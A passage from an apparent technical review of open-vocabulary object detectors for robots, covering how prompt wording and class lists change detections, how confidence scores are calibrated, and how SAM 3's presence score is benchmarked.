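The table compares NoM to sinks and to a "CLIP veto", which uses CLIP to reject doubtful reports after detection. It gives takeovers per 100 labelled objects whose names are not in the prompt.

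| Prompt with eight classes | Grounding DINO-L, AP50 | Grounding DINO-L, takeovers | LLMDet-L, AP50 | LLMDet-L, takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.8 | 52.1 | 63.6 | 58.3 |
| 24 attention sinks | 63.8 | 24.6 | 66.7 | 45.2 |
| CLIP veto | 51.8 | 41.2 | 60.6 | 47.2 |
| NoM | 68.6 | 10.6 | 72.2 | 24.8 |

NoM recovers 79% of the loss from omission for Grounding DINO-L and 66% for LLMDet-L. The veto removes some takeovers but lowers AP50, presumably because it also rejects correct detections. CLIP's predictions about the scene are evidently more useful as context for the detector than as a veto on its output.

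NoM also reduces reports of absent objects. When the prompt names one absent class, Grounding DINO-L makes a false report in 9.5% of photographs with NoM, 22.9% with sinks, and 4.5% with both.

However, NoM does not help Grounding DINO-L find more objects. Of 3,871 prompted objects in the COCO test, NoM recovered 91 that the detector had missed and lost 140 that it had found. The higher AP50 comes from fewer false detections. That suits a robot that acts when it detects something, but a robot that acts when it detects nothing, such as one that lights the stove when it finds no child, would be slightly worse off.

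NoM can also reduce accuracy when the prompt already includes every class name. Adding its names to the full 80-name prompt lowered AP50 by 2.3 points for Grounding DINO-L and 0.9 for LLMDet-L. On pothole photographs, where "pothole" was the only class, Grounding DINO-L lost 10.2 points.

### Longer lists can hurt too

Grounding DINO found far fewer objects in aerial photographs when the prompt contained a long list of class names. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) reports that it found 218 of 86,558 labelled objects when prompted with 80 class names at once, and 2,650 when the prompt listed only the classes present in each image, about three on average. Prompting for those classes one at a time raised the number to 3,409, but precision fell from 70% to 60%. That drop is roughly what one would expect if the detector gave the prompted name to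 objects whose own names had been left out. A robot could not copy either of the shorter prompts exactly, because it would have to know in advance which classes were in view.

Very long lists also exceed the text encoder's 256-token limit, so software splits them into chunks and runs the detector once for each. The names in one chunk then provide no context for the names in another. *SL-Ground* (2026) reports that a version of LVIS needs 31 chunks and that Grounding DINO's merged output then contains overlapping boxes with different labels. *DETR-ViP* (2026) lists results for MM-Grounding DINO on LVIS that range from 43.6 to less than 1, depending on the chunk size.

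Vision-language models that write boxes as text may respond differently again. Zhang and colleagues measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL. Listing all 80 classes before the image, when the model could report only eight of them, lowered F1 from 37.5% to 28.3%. The long list slightly improved the model's representation of the image but interfered with its writing of the answer.

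### Looking for a person in a forest

Kim and colleagues studied a case where people would have good reason to vary the list of objects to detect. A rescue team may search for a missing person alone, or also for a dropped hat or bag. The researchers took 31,897 pictures of forest scenes, most with clothes, hats, shoes, gloves or bags on the ground. They combined the test portion with an existing collection of images of people in forests, for a total of 14,980 test images and 20,895 labelled people.

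OWLv2 scored an AP of 58.0 for "person" no matter which belongings the prompt also named, as expected from its late-interaction design. GLIP's AP rose from 48.6 when the prompt named only "person" to 58.7 when it also named "gloves". Grounding DINO's AP varied between 55.2 and 58.7, and OmDet-Turbo's between 51.4 and 54.3.

These averages do not show whether the detector finds the same people each time. When all five belongings were added to the prompt, Grounding DINO's AP for "person" rose from 56.5 to 57.8. Yet the published percentages imply that it missed about 184 people it had found with the shorter prompt, and found only about 67 it had previously missed. Some of the losses may be due to the test, which kept at most 100 boxes per image across all the names.

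That limit matters much less at a threshold of 0.5, where the losses are larger. Grounding DINO lost an average of 3.3% of the people it had found with "person" alone. OmDet-Turbo lost 11.4% on average and 36% with the worst prompt, even though its AP never varied by more than 2.9 points. AP depends on the order of the scores, so it can stay almost the same when all the scores fall together, but a robot with a fixed threshold would stop detecting some of the people.

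Fine-tuning on forest images made the detections more stable. OmDet-Turbo's worst loss at the same threshold fell from 36% to 2.3%. But the early-fusion detectors came to depend on the six-name training prompt. After fine-tuning, GLIP's AP for "clothes" was 70.3 when the prompt listed all six names and 22.1 when it contained only "clothes".

False alarms followed a similar pattern in the 4,400 images without people. Before fine-tuning, naming the belongings in the prompt reduced OmDet-Turbo's false "person" boxes from 3,686 to 2,642 but did not help GLIP, which returned about 90,000 either way. After fine-tuning, the longer prompt reduced false boxes from 3,790 to 1,375 for OmDet-Turbo and from 27,913 to 3,172 for GLIP. OWLv2 returned none before fine-tuning and 216 with either prompt afterward.

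Better labels for the belongings can explain only part of the change in the fine-tuned GLIP. Its false boxes fell by almost 25,000, but boxes that closely overlapped a labelled belonging accounted for only about 4,000 of that drop. As in the COCO experiments, the extra names probably also changed the scores.

### Other names for the same object

OWLv2 is stable with different lists, but its accuracy still depends on the name used for the target. The effect of changing a name is hard to predict from the meanings of the words. In the forest images, replacing "clothes" with "clothing" lowered OWLv2's AP for clothes from 24.4 to 15.3. Using "hiker" for people lowered OWLv2's AP by only 1.5 points but lowered GLIP's from 56.8 to 22.2. Some replacements helped, such as "garment", which raised Grounding DINO's AP for clothes from 4.1 to 31.3.

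Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, tested such substitutions more systematically. They chose 30 classes each from COCO and LVIS and wrote several equivalent prompts for every class, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". They tested each prompt only on photographs that contained its class. For each class, they measured the gap in AP50 between the best and worst wording, then averaged the gaps. Two people also judged whether the wordings were natural and equivalent, and the table shows how the gaps change when only wordings accepted by both are kept.

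| Average gap between best and worst wording, in AP50 points | COCO, all wordings | COCO, accepted by both | LVIS, all wordings | LVIS, accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-T | 23.4 | 22.4 | 29.9 | 26.6 |
| OWL-ViT | 19.8 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 5.1 |
| OWLv2 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 7.8 |

The gap between the best and worst wordings overstates what an ordinary user would notice. For two wordings chosen at random, Grounding DINO-T's average gap was 9.5 points on COCO and 16.8 on LVIS. Most of the large gap for OWL-ViT, the late-interaction predecessor of OWLv2, disappears with the stricter selection, but Grounding DINO-T's gap hardly shrinks. For the class "person", which matters more to a robot than most classes do, Grounding DINO-T's best and worst wordings were 38 points apart.

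On LVIS, adding "a photo of a" before the class name reduced Grounding DINO-T's AP50 from 62.3 to 35.5, while OWLv2's stayed at 72.3. One possible reason for the drop is that Grounding DINO scores each word separately, so a region may earn a high score by matching "photo".

Wording also affects whether a detector reports objects that are absent. In a smaller trial, Thakur and Singhal prompted OWL-ViT for classes missing from 100 photographs. In about 6% of the 2,799 combinations of photograph and class, some wordings produced a false report and others did not.

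Running several wordings and merging the boxes does not always beat using the plain class name alone. One method, which favours boxes found with several wordings, raised Grounding DINO-T's AP50 on COCO to 78.2 from an average of 75.2 for single wordings, but the plain class name reached 83.3 with far less computation. For OWL-ViT, merging did better, scoring 67.0 against 62.3 for the plain name. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) found no gain in accuracy from combining wordings in a system that uses CLIP to choose among the boxes of a conventional detector.

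### Trade terms and street scenes

Plain names also did best on construction sites. In *Vision–Language Models in Construction*, Madaschi, Taherian and colleagues (2026) tested Grounding DINO on 144 photographs of 48 kinds of object. Everyday names gave an F1 of 0.561. Synonyms, such as "barricade" for "construction barrier", did almost as well on average, at 0.555. Technical terms from industry standards scored 0.483, their plurals 0.454 and full definitions 0.314.

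The technical terms did not always mean the same thing as the ordinary names, which may account for some of the drop. For a split-system air conditioner, the technical prompt was "ducted air-conditioner", although many split systems have no ducts. The low score for definitions is easier to interpret. A robot that copies a sentence from a safety manual into its prompt is likely to get worse detections than one that uses the object's ordinary name.

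Madaschi and colleagues also compared naming one object with naming several in one prompt. Naming several raised F1 from 0.547 to 0.577 indoors and lowered it from 0.575 to 0.520 outdoors. With so few photographs and no margins of error, this is weak evidence that the two settings differ. In one picture, adding "duct" to the prompt when no duct was present produced a box around something else, but the objects that were present were still detected correctly.

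Rewording a prompt sometimes improves the results because the new word describes the target better. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports that prompting with "person" in street scenes also detected figures on advertising billboards, and that switching to "pedestrian" solved the problem. The billboard detections were arguably correct, since a picture of a person matches the word "person". A household robot might similarly need to distinguish a child from a photograph of one on the fridge.

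A longer prompt can help a detector find rare objects. *SearchAD* (2026) found that short, precise prompts usually suited Grounding DINO, but for "rollator", a wheeled walking frame, the best prompt was "A person walking with their rollator." With a less suitable prompt for the same object, the model gave a car a score of 0.43.

### What the design does and does not predict

Early fusion alone is not enough to predict how much accuracy a detector loses to omission. Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors that use text while processing the image and expected all of them to lose accuracy with eight names. Six did, but HDINO-T and OV-DEIM-S did not. OV-DEIM-S uses the text only to select candidate regions, which may explain its result. HDINO-T's result has no equally simple explanation.

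Training seems to matter as well. Grounding DINO-B, which had COCO's labels in its training data, lost 3.0 points, while Grounding DINO-L lost 16.2. A robotics team should measure the drop for the exact model it plans to use, which takes only two runs over the same labelled images.

Rewording the prompt probably has little effect on detectors that keep text out of the image features. Scores for all three such detectors, OWLv2, YOLOE and WeDetect, changed by less than half a point.

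Even in these detectors, the final reports can depend on the rest of the list if the program gives each region only its best-scoring label. When Zhang and colleagues removed an object's own name from OWLv2's prompt, the correct label could no longer outscore the wrong one, and the share of takeovers was 24.7 percentage points higher than when they removed the name of an absent class. A program that applies a threshold to each name separately avoids this dependence, but it may report the same vase as both "vase" and "bowl".

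### Fixing the list in advance

A robotics team can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a list of object names, testing it and never changing it. The measured error rates then apply to the prompt the robot uses, and nobody can cause the detector to miss a person by adding "hat" to the list. With OWLv2, the team only has to keep the wording of each name the same, provided the program treats the names separately, but with Grounding DINO it has to keep the whole list the same, including any names that serve only as context.

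The right wording depends on the detector. Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, searched for the best prompts for cowpea flowers and pods with four detectors, and found that wording that worked well for one could make another fail. For most combinations of detector and object, prompts chosen on computer-generated images did at least as well in real fields as prompts chosen on labelled photographs. A team might therefore be able to compare wordings in simulation before collecting many photographs, though it would still need real ones to measure the error rates.

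The objects in a room can change while the list in the prompt stays the same. If someone brings in a large doll and "doll" is not in the prompt, the detector may label it "child". The test images have to include the kinds of unlisted object that the robot will encounter.

A fixed list also doesn't suit some robots. In the navigation system of Oh and colleagues, GPT-4o writes a new list of hazards every few seconds, so the detector keeps receiving untested combinations of names. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) partly solves this for Grounding DINO by scoring every name against the same fixed background of other names. Adding a name then leaves the existing scores unchanged, though the new name may still be a poor prompt.

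A simpler compromise is to run the detector twice, with "child" and a few other critical names in a fixed prompt and the changing hazards in another. The second pass adds time, and Grounding DINO-L took over half a second per image in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The robot could then rely on tested error rates for the critical names and treat the other detections as hints. But it would have no tested way to find hazards the team had not thought of, and finding them was a large part of the reason to use an open-vocabulary detector.

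## What does a confidence score mean?

Even with a fixed prompt, a robot has to decide how much weight to give a detection's score. A score of 0.7 on a "child" box means a 70% chance that the box contains a child only if the detector is calibrated, so that its scores match the share of detections that are correct: about 70% of those scored near 0.7, and about 20% of those scored near 0.2. The scores of Grounding DINO and OWLv2 are not guaranteed to be calibrated, because they measure how similar an image region is to the prompt rather than how often such detections are correct.

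### Measuring calibration

To check a detector's calibration, researchers run it on labelled images, sort its detections into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that are correct. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. If the detector is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the detector is under-confident, or correct more often than its scores suggest, and points below mean it is over-confident.

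The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of reports in bin b, N is the total number of reports, and p_b and c_b are the precision and average score of the reports in bin b. Suppose a detector makes 100 reports of cups, which fall into three bins.

| Average score | Reports | Right | Precision | Precision minus score |
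|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.13. If the gaps kept their signs, the over-confidence in the top bin would cancel some of the under-confidence in the others, and the weighted average would have an absolute value of only 0.09. The ECE can therefore be larger than the absolute value of the average signed gap, but never smaller.

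A low ECE doesn't make the scores useful. In this example 55 of the 100 reports are right, so a detector that gave every report a score of 0.55 would have an ECE of zero. But its scores would not help the robot tell the right reports from the wrong ones.

### What counts as a right report?

Calibration is harder to define for detectors than for models that give each image one label, partly because objects the detector misses have no score. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, point out that calibration based only on a detector's output can therefore describe precision but not recall. A detector that found ten of 100 children, and gave each of the ten a score of 1, would be perfectly calibrated, but a robot could not use its scores to judge how far to trust an empty result.

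Another reason is that whether a detection counts as "right" depends on the minimum IoU. When Küppers and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.6 to 0.75, the calibration error of Faster R-CNN, an older detector with a fixed list of classes, rose from 19.2% to 32.5%, although the detector's output did not change. The choice matters most for small objects. A box 10 pixels wide that is 4 pixels too far to the left has an IoU of 0.43 with the correct box, while a box 100 pixels wide with the same offset has an IoU of 0.92. For this reason, *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies people who appear tiny in infrared drone images, replaces IoU with another similarity measure.

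A score can also stand for how well the box fits. Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, give a general definition that covers both readings. The score should match the average of some function of the IoU, which can be a yes-or-no cut-off or the IoU itself. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, prefer the IoU itself. A box with an IoU of 0.48 should ideally score 0.48 under their definition, but 0 under a cut-off of 0.5.

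Improving one kind of calibration can worsen another. Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted the scores of the Deformable DETR detector to match its precision at an IoU of 0.5. The ECE fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but a measure that also accounts for how well the boxes fit rose from 13.2% to 16.3%. The first measure is the relevant one for a robot that only needs to know whether a child is in the room, while the second matters more for a robot about to close its gripper around a cup.

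Whether a detector appears over-confident also depends on the score threshold and filtering steps used to select its detections, so a claim of over-confidence means little unless it states both. Researchers often measure calibration on detections that score above 0.3. Kuzucu and colleagues found that one method, Cal-DETR, performed best at that threshold but did worse than a simple one-parameter correction at all the others. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN was over-confident about giraffes and elephants after the usual filtering of its raw boxes, but not before.

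### Large objects and specific names score higher

Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, measured how scores vary with object size. They used 80 photographs for each of eight COCO classes, and prompts of the form "a dog". Objects covering fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 × 32) counted as small, and those covering at least 9,216 pixels (96 × 96) counted as large.

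| Detector | Mean score, small objects | Mean score, large objects | Correlation between score and log area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.180 | 0.520 | 0.58 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.085 | 0.279 | 0.36 |
| YOLO-World | 0.145 | 0.615 | 0.64 |

Medium-sized objects averaged 0.317 with Grounding DINO. The pattern also appeared when Soon and Hsieh ran Grounding DINO on 1,816 labelled objects from LVIS, where small objects averaged 0.110 and large ones 0.301. The correlation there was weaker overall (0.37) but reached 0.49 for rare classes.

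Soon and Hsieh then kept the image and the box the same and made the prompt more general, from "a dog" to "a pet", "an animal" and finally "an object". Over the eight classes, Grounding DINO's mean score for large objects fell from 0.403 to 0.194. In a further test that varied both size and wording, the most general prompt lowered the score by 0.22 for large objects and by 0.10 for small ones. Soon and Hsieh attribute the smaller drop to a floor effect, in which scores near zero have little room to fall. However, the proportional drop was about the same, at a little over half for both sizes.

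Synonyms can have a similar effect. Thakur and Singhal show that OWL-ViT, given a photograph of a person at a food truck, returns the same box with a score of 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". A threshold of 0.10 would discard the box only when the prompt is "human". Lundqvist and colleagues report a wider range of scores for a single object, from 0.78 with one prompt to 0.15 with another.

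A lower score can be appropriate. Small objects, for example, are often harder to recognise, so a calibrated detector should be less confident about them. Showing that their scores are too low requires comparing the scores with the share of small-object detections that are correct. The wording results are hard to justify, however, because a dog is just as certainly an object as it is a dog.

Soon and Hsieh made this comparison with 56,630 reports that scored at least 0.05. They found under-confidence at every object size, with an average gap of 0.384 for small objects and 0.205 for large ones. They also give ECEs of 0.102 for small objects and 0.110 for large ones. An ECE cannot be smaller than the average signed gap over the same reports, so the gaps of 0.384 and 0.205 must have been averaged differently. They may give every bin equal weight, even though most reports fall into low-scoring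 bins where the gap is small. Judged by ECE, small objects are no worse calibrated than large ones, so the evidence that their scores are too low is weaker than the gap of 0.384 suggests.

### Choosing a threshold by object size

A single threshold removes far more small objects than large ones, whether or not the small objects' lower scores are justified. Soon and Hsieh calculated, for each object size, the threshold at which Grounding DINO finds a given share of the objects.

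| Share of objects found | Threshold for small objects | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.186 | 0.302 | 0.645 |
| 50% | 0.129 | 0.234 | 0.476 |
| 70% | 0.088 | 0.184 | 0.350 |

With the threshold of 0.35 from the guide to the Grounding DINO code, the detector would find 70% of the large objects in this test but fewer than 30% of the small and medium-sized ones.

An object's size in a robot's camera image depends on its distance from the camera. If the camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, a cup 10 centimetres tall appears 20 pixels tall from three metres away and 120 pixels tall from half a metre, so the same cup is "small" at the first distance and "large" at the second. A robot that is only looking for the cup can use a low confidence threshold at a distance, then move closer to check the result.

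When a robot checks that a cup or a child is absent, it has no box to measure. But it can use its depth camera to work out how large a child beside the stove would appear, and choose the confidence threshold for that size.

Soon and Hsieh compared a shared threshold with the best threshold for each object size, which they chose using the test labels. Separate thresholds raised F1, which balances precision and recall, by 0.102 for large objects but by only 0.001 for small ones. This suggests that the shared threshold already gave small objects about the best balance of precision and recall, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that changing the threshold cannot recover them. A robot checking that an area is clear might still use a lower threshold, accepting many false alarms to find 70% of the small objects instead of 30%.

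Soon and Hsieh also propose a correction that raises the scores of smaller objects:

s′ = s^(1/T)

The correction divides the logarithm of each score by a number, T. T is chosen separately for small, medium and large objects so that the divided logarithms are equally spread out in all three groups. Choosing T this way requires no labelled images. T is 1.28 for small objects, 1.06 for medium ones and 1 for large ones, so a small object's score of 0.18 becomes 0.26, while a large object's score stays the same.

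On 79 combinations of photograph and class in which both small and large objects were present, the correction raised the share of small objects found among the ten highest-scoring reports from 34.7% to 41.5%. But AP for the combined list of small and large objects fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because false reports of small objects also moved up the ranking. On the larger set of reports, the ECE for small objects fell by about half, to 0.047.

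The fall in AP is evidence against the correction. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (Gilg, Teepe and colleagues, 2021) proves that expected AP is highest when reports are ranked by their chance of being right, if the reports are independent. The correction does not change the order within each size group, so the loss must come from reports of small objects overtaking reports of large ones. If those small-object reports had been more likely to be right, AP should have risen. Gilg and colleagues' own correction, which uses labelled images to learn how often reports of each size are right, raised AP for the CenterNet detector from 40.3 to 40.6.

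### Is CLIP the cause?

Soon and Hsieh call both effects structurally inevitable consequences of CLIP's training, which matches whole images with captions. Their explanation for the size effect treats a region's vector as an average over its pixels, each of which adds some random noise. With fewer pixels, less of the noise cancels out, so the vector points further away from the text vector. The expected score is then approximately

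cos θ × (1 − κ / 2a),

where a is the region's area in pixels, θ is the angle between the text vector and a noise-free region vector, and κ depends on the amount of noise. For the wording effect, they argue that CLIP learns to place "a dog" close to pictures of dogs, while "an object" matches everything loosely.

All the evidence for the wording effect comes from Grounding DINO, which takes its text vectors from BERT, a language model trained only on text. OWL-ViT does build on CLIP, but like its successor OWLv2, it scores each region from a single image vector rather than an average over the pixels in the box.

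The formula also fits the measurements poorly. Suppose that small, medium and large objects typically cover 500, 3,000 and 20,000 pixels. With κ chosen to match Grounding DINO's mean scores for small and large objects, the formula predicts a mean of about 0.47 for medium ones, but the measured mean was 0.317. The measured scores keep rising at sizes where the noise should already have averaged out.

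Detectors without a text encoder have a related problem. Gilg and colleagues raised the AP of CenterNet, DETR and YOLOv3, which all use a fixed list of classes, by adjusting scores according to box size. This suggests that the same score meant different chances of being correct at different box sizes. The adjustment did little for detectors that propose regions before classifying them, and it tended to help larger models less. A size-related bias can evidently arise without CLIP, though its cause and direction may differ between detectors.

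Soon and Hsieh tested one alternative explanation, that small objects score lower because other things hide more of them. Among 640 large objects, they found no correlation between the score and their estimate of how much of the object was hidden. They accept that image resolution, background clutter, the quality of the candidate regions and the frequency of the class may all contribute. A useful next experiment would shrink the same photographs in steps, changing an object's size in pixels but not its surroundings. A simpler explanation for the wording effect is that training data usually label a dog "dog" and hardly ever "object".

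The data show only that scores rose with object size in all three detectors and that Grounding DINO's scores fell as the object's name became more general. A robotics team can plan for both effects without knowing the cause, but it shouldn't assume that a detector built without CLIP will avoid them.

### Under-confident about dogs, over-confident about tractors

Soon and Hsieh's finding of under-confidence is compatible with the finding by Ruis and colleagues that detectors confidently report absent objects, because Soon and Hsieh prompted for objects that were in the photographs. Even a low-scoring "dog" box is quite likely to be right if there is a dog in the picture, but if there is no dog, every "dog" box is wrong, whatever its score.

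Suppose that in 100 images with a dog, a detector makes 50 reports with scores near 0.4, of which 40 are right. In 100 images without a dog, it makes 30 such reports. If a share π of all images contains a dog, the precision of these reports is

0.4π / (0.5π + 0.3(1 − π)).

| Share of images with a dog | Precision of reports scored near 0.4 | The score is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | under-confident |
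| 50% | 0.50 | slightly under-confident |
| 37.5% | 0.40 | calibrated |
| 10% | 0.125 | over-confident |

Every row describes the same detector. The conditions for a robot that checks for hazards will usually match the rows near the bottom of the table or fall beyond the last one, because most of the rooms it looks at contain no gas bottle and no child at the stove.

The other numbers in the formula can change as well. The count of 30 false reports depends on what else is in the room and, in an early-fusion detector, on the other names in the prompt. Calibration therefore depends on the mix of images and prompts as well as on the detector. If the robot moves from a tidy flat to a house full of soft toys, the old figures may no longer apply.

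### Turning scores into probabilities

Engineers can recalibrate a detector without retraining it. They run it on labelled images and fit a function that converts each score into the observed chance of being right. Platt scaling uses a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, A and B:

log(s′ / (1 − s′)) = A × log(s / (1 − s)) + B

If A is 1, Platt scaling multiplies the odds by a constant. In the example above, reports with a score of 0.4 were right 80% of the time when every image contained a dog. Multiplying the odds by six would correct this, turning 0.4 into 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.6. But if the robot works in a house where only one image in ten contains a dog, its "80%" reports will be right one time in eight. Recalibrating on images that all contain the target would make this robot's scores less accurate than the raw ones.

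Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the curve. It finds the best-fitting function that never falls as the score rises. On the three bins of cup reports, it would convert 0.3 to 0.40 and both 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.70, so the robot could no longer tell the top two bins apart.

This flexibility is risky when there are few examples. If every report at the top of the range is right in the calibration images, isotonic regression gives such reports a probability of exactly 1. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling on 15 tabular datasets. By its measure, the model was dangerously over-confident on six datasets without correction, 11 with isotonic regression and three with Platt scaling.

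Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling on detectors when there was plenty of suitable data. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a separate function for each COCO class and measured how far the scores were from the IoU. Platt scaling reduced Grounding DINO's error from 13.8% to 8.9%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 7.7%. GLIP's error fell from 13.0% to 9.2% with Platt scaling and to 7.7% with isotonic regression. Neither method noticeably changed the accuracy of the detections.

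The calibration images have to resemble those the detector will see later. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression for Deformable DETR on COCO photographs, the detector's ECE on other COCO photographs fell from 12.8% to 1.3%. When they fitted it on Objects365, another large collection of everyday scenes, the ECE on COCO was 14.2%, worse than with no correction. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in unfamiliar settings, adds that the errors can vary by class, size and part of the image, and that they are hard to correct without labelled images from the new setting.

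Recalibration can also take the size and position of the box into account. Küppers and colleagues did this for SSD, an older detector with a fixed list of classes, and measured the calibration error separately for boxes of different widths and heights. Recalibrating from the score alone reduced the error from 11.4% to 10.7%, while including width and height reduced it to 4.7%. In another detector, they found that miscalibration grew towards the edges of the image, which is where a child walking into the robot's view would first appear.

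### Rare and new prompts

Each of these refinements requires more labelled examples. Estimating a precision of about 0.8 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 250 reports. Doing so for each combination of five score ranges and three object sizes would take about 3,700 for a single prompt. Smooth methods such as Platt scaling need fewer because they share information between scores, but they still can't calibrate a class with only a handful of examples.

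In *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021) recalibrated a detector separately for each LVIS class. Many classes had too few labelled examples to set any aside, so the researchers calibrated on the training images. They then ranked the detections for all classes in a single list, which gives a higher AP when scores are comparable across classes. Platt scaling raised AP on this list from 27.8 to 29.5, but lowered it for rare classes from 16.1 to 13.1. When they fitted Platt scaling to the test images instead, AP for rare classes rose to 22.2. This suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of suitable examples, although fitting to the test images isn't a fair test of the method.

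A new prompt has no labelled reports. A team could borrow the correction from a similar class, but Lundqvist and colleagues cite evidence that existing calibration methods fail for unseen classes in models based on CLIP. *ProCal* (2026) uses a separate vision-language model to adjust the scores of classes that a detector did not see in training. The adjusted scores rank boxes better, which helps a robot choose between two of them, but they do not show how often the higher-scoring box is right.

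Some papers use "calibration" for the much simpler task of choosing a threshold. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result on LVIS, 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World, and applied it to a different test. In the cowpea study by Lundqvist and colleagues, the best thresholds were 0.10 for OWLv2 and 0.24 for YOLO-World. The best threshold was lower on the plants than on LVIS for OWLv2 but higher for YOLO-World, so a team can't adapt thresholds to a new task by adding or subtracting the same amount for every detector.

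A team that always prompts with "child" can collect several thousand images from the robot's own camera, most of them without a child, and recalibrate the score for that prompt. Conformal risk control, which chooses a threshold to keep an average error rate below a limit, doesn't require converting scores into probabilities but still needs representative images. Neither approach suits the navigation system of Oh and colleagues, because its list of hazards keeps changing. The robot can use the score for a new hazard to decide where to look first, but nobody will have measured how often detections with that score are correct.

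## Does a separate judgement of presence solve the problem?

A region's low score for "child" may mean that the image contains no child, or that it contains one but the region fits it badly. Most open-vocabulary detectors combine both possibilities in one score. SAM 3 separates them by giving the whole image a presence score and each candidate region a match score, which estimates how likely the region is to show the concept if the concept occurs in the image.

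### One score for the image, another for the region

SAM 3 multiplies the two to get the final score of a region:

P(region matches) = P(region matches, given that the concept is in the image) × P(concept is in the image)

Suppose a coat on a chair has a match score of 0.9 for "child", and the program keeps regions that score at least 0.5. With a presence score of 0.1, the coat's final score is 0.09 and the program discards it. With a presence score of 0.9, the final score is 0.81 and the robot receives a "child" mask.

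All 200 candidate regions in an image share the same presence score. Since no match score can exceed 1, the detector returns no regions when the presence score is below 0.5. Even at a presence score of 0.8, it leaves out every region with a match score below 0.625.

Carion and colleagues separated recognition from localisation because recognising an object often depends on the rest of the scene, while finding its edges depends on local detail. They argue that a candidate region does worse when it has to learn both. They trained the presence score on images with and without the concept, but the match scores only on images that contain it. Training the match scores on absent concepts as well made the overall results slightly worse. The match scores have therefore only learned to pick out the object in images known to contain it.

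### How to measure "is it there?"

SAM 3 came with a new benchmark, SA-Co. Its main image test set, SA-Co/Gold, has about 169,000 image-phrase pairs, and in 84.4% of them the phrase names something that isn't in the image. Some of these phrases nearly match the image, such as "red rose" for a picture of a pink one. A model that never returned anything would be right on 84.4% of the pairs, so plain accuracy would be a poor measure.

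Carion and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. They count a "yes" whenever the model returns at least one mask with a score above 0.5, wherever the mask is. If TP and FN are the numbers of present phrases answered yes and no, and FP and TN are the same for absent phrases, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect model has an MCC of 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. MCC also depends on how often the concept is present. A detector that finds 90% of present concepts and correctly returns nothing for 90% of absent ones has an MCC of 0.70 on SA-Co/Gold's mix of present and absent concepts, but would have an MCC of 0.80 if half the concepts were present.

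Detectors with the same MCC can suit different jobs. On this mix, a detector that missed 24% of present concepts and falsely reported 1% of absent ones would have an MCC of about 0.82, as would one that missed 5% and falsely reported 5.5%. The second would be safer for a robot that lights the stove when it finds no child.

A separate measure covers localisation. It is the F1 of the masks for phrases whose objects are present, averaged over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95. The benchmark's main score, cgF1, is this F1 (in per cent) multiplied by the MCC, so good masks cannot make up for poor judgement of presence. *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which image-editing models had to paint the prompted objects black. They produced coherent masks but tended to paint something even when the object was absent, so their MCC, and therefore their cgF1, stayed close to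 zero.

| Model, masks on SA-Co/Gold | MCC | Localisation F1 | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO-T | 0.15 | 16.2 | 3.3 |
| LLMDet-L | 0.21 | 27.3 | 6.5 |
| OWLv2 | 0.46 | 36.8 | 17.3 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 0.57 | 42.0 | 24.6 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| Humans (estimate) | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |

Each figure is an average over seven parts of the test, so cgF1 is not exactly the product of the other two columns. For detectors that return only boxes, the original SAM turned the boxes into masks.

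SAM 3 scores far higher than the older detectors on both measures, but a high score on one doesn't always come with a high score on the other. *Falcon Perception* (2026) describes a model whose localisation F1 of 62.1 is close to SAM 3's but whose MCC is only 0.64.

The human figures also need care, because people disagree about what a phrase covers. Three people annotated each present phrase, and the benchmark compares a model with whichever annotation matches its output best. The human estimate likewise uses the best-matching pair of annotators. On the image-phrase pairs with three annotations, this rule gives humans an MCC of 0.99, while two annotators picked at random reach only 0.87. Some of any model's "errors" on this test are probably reasonable readings of a vague phrase.

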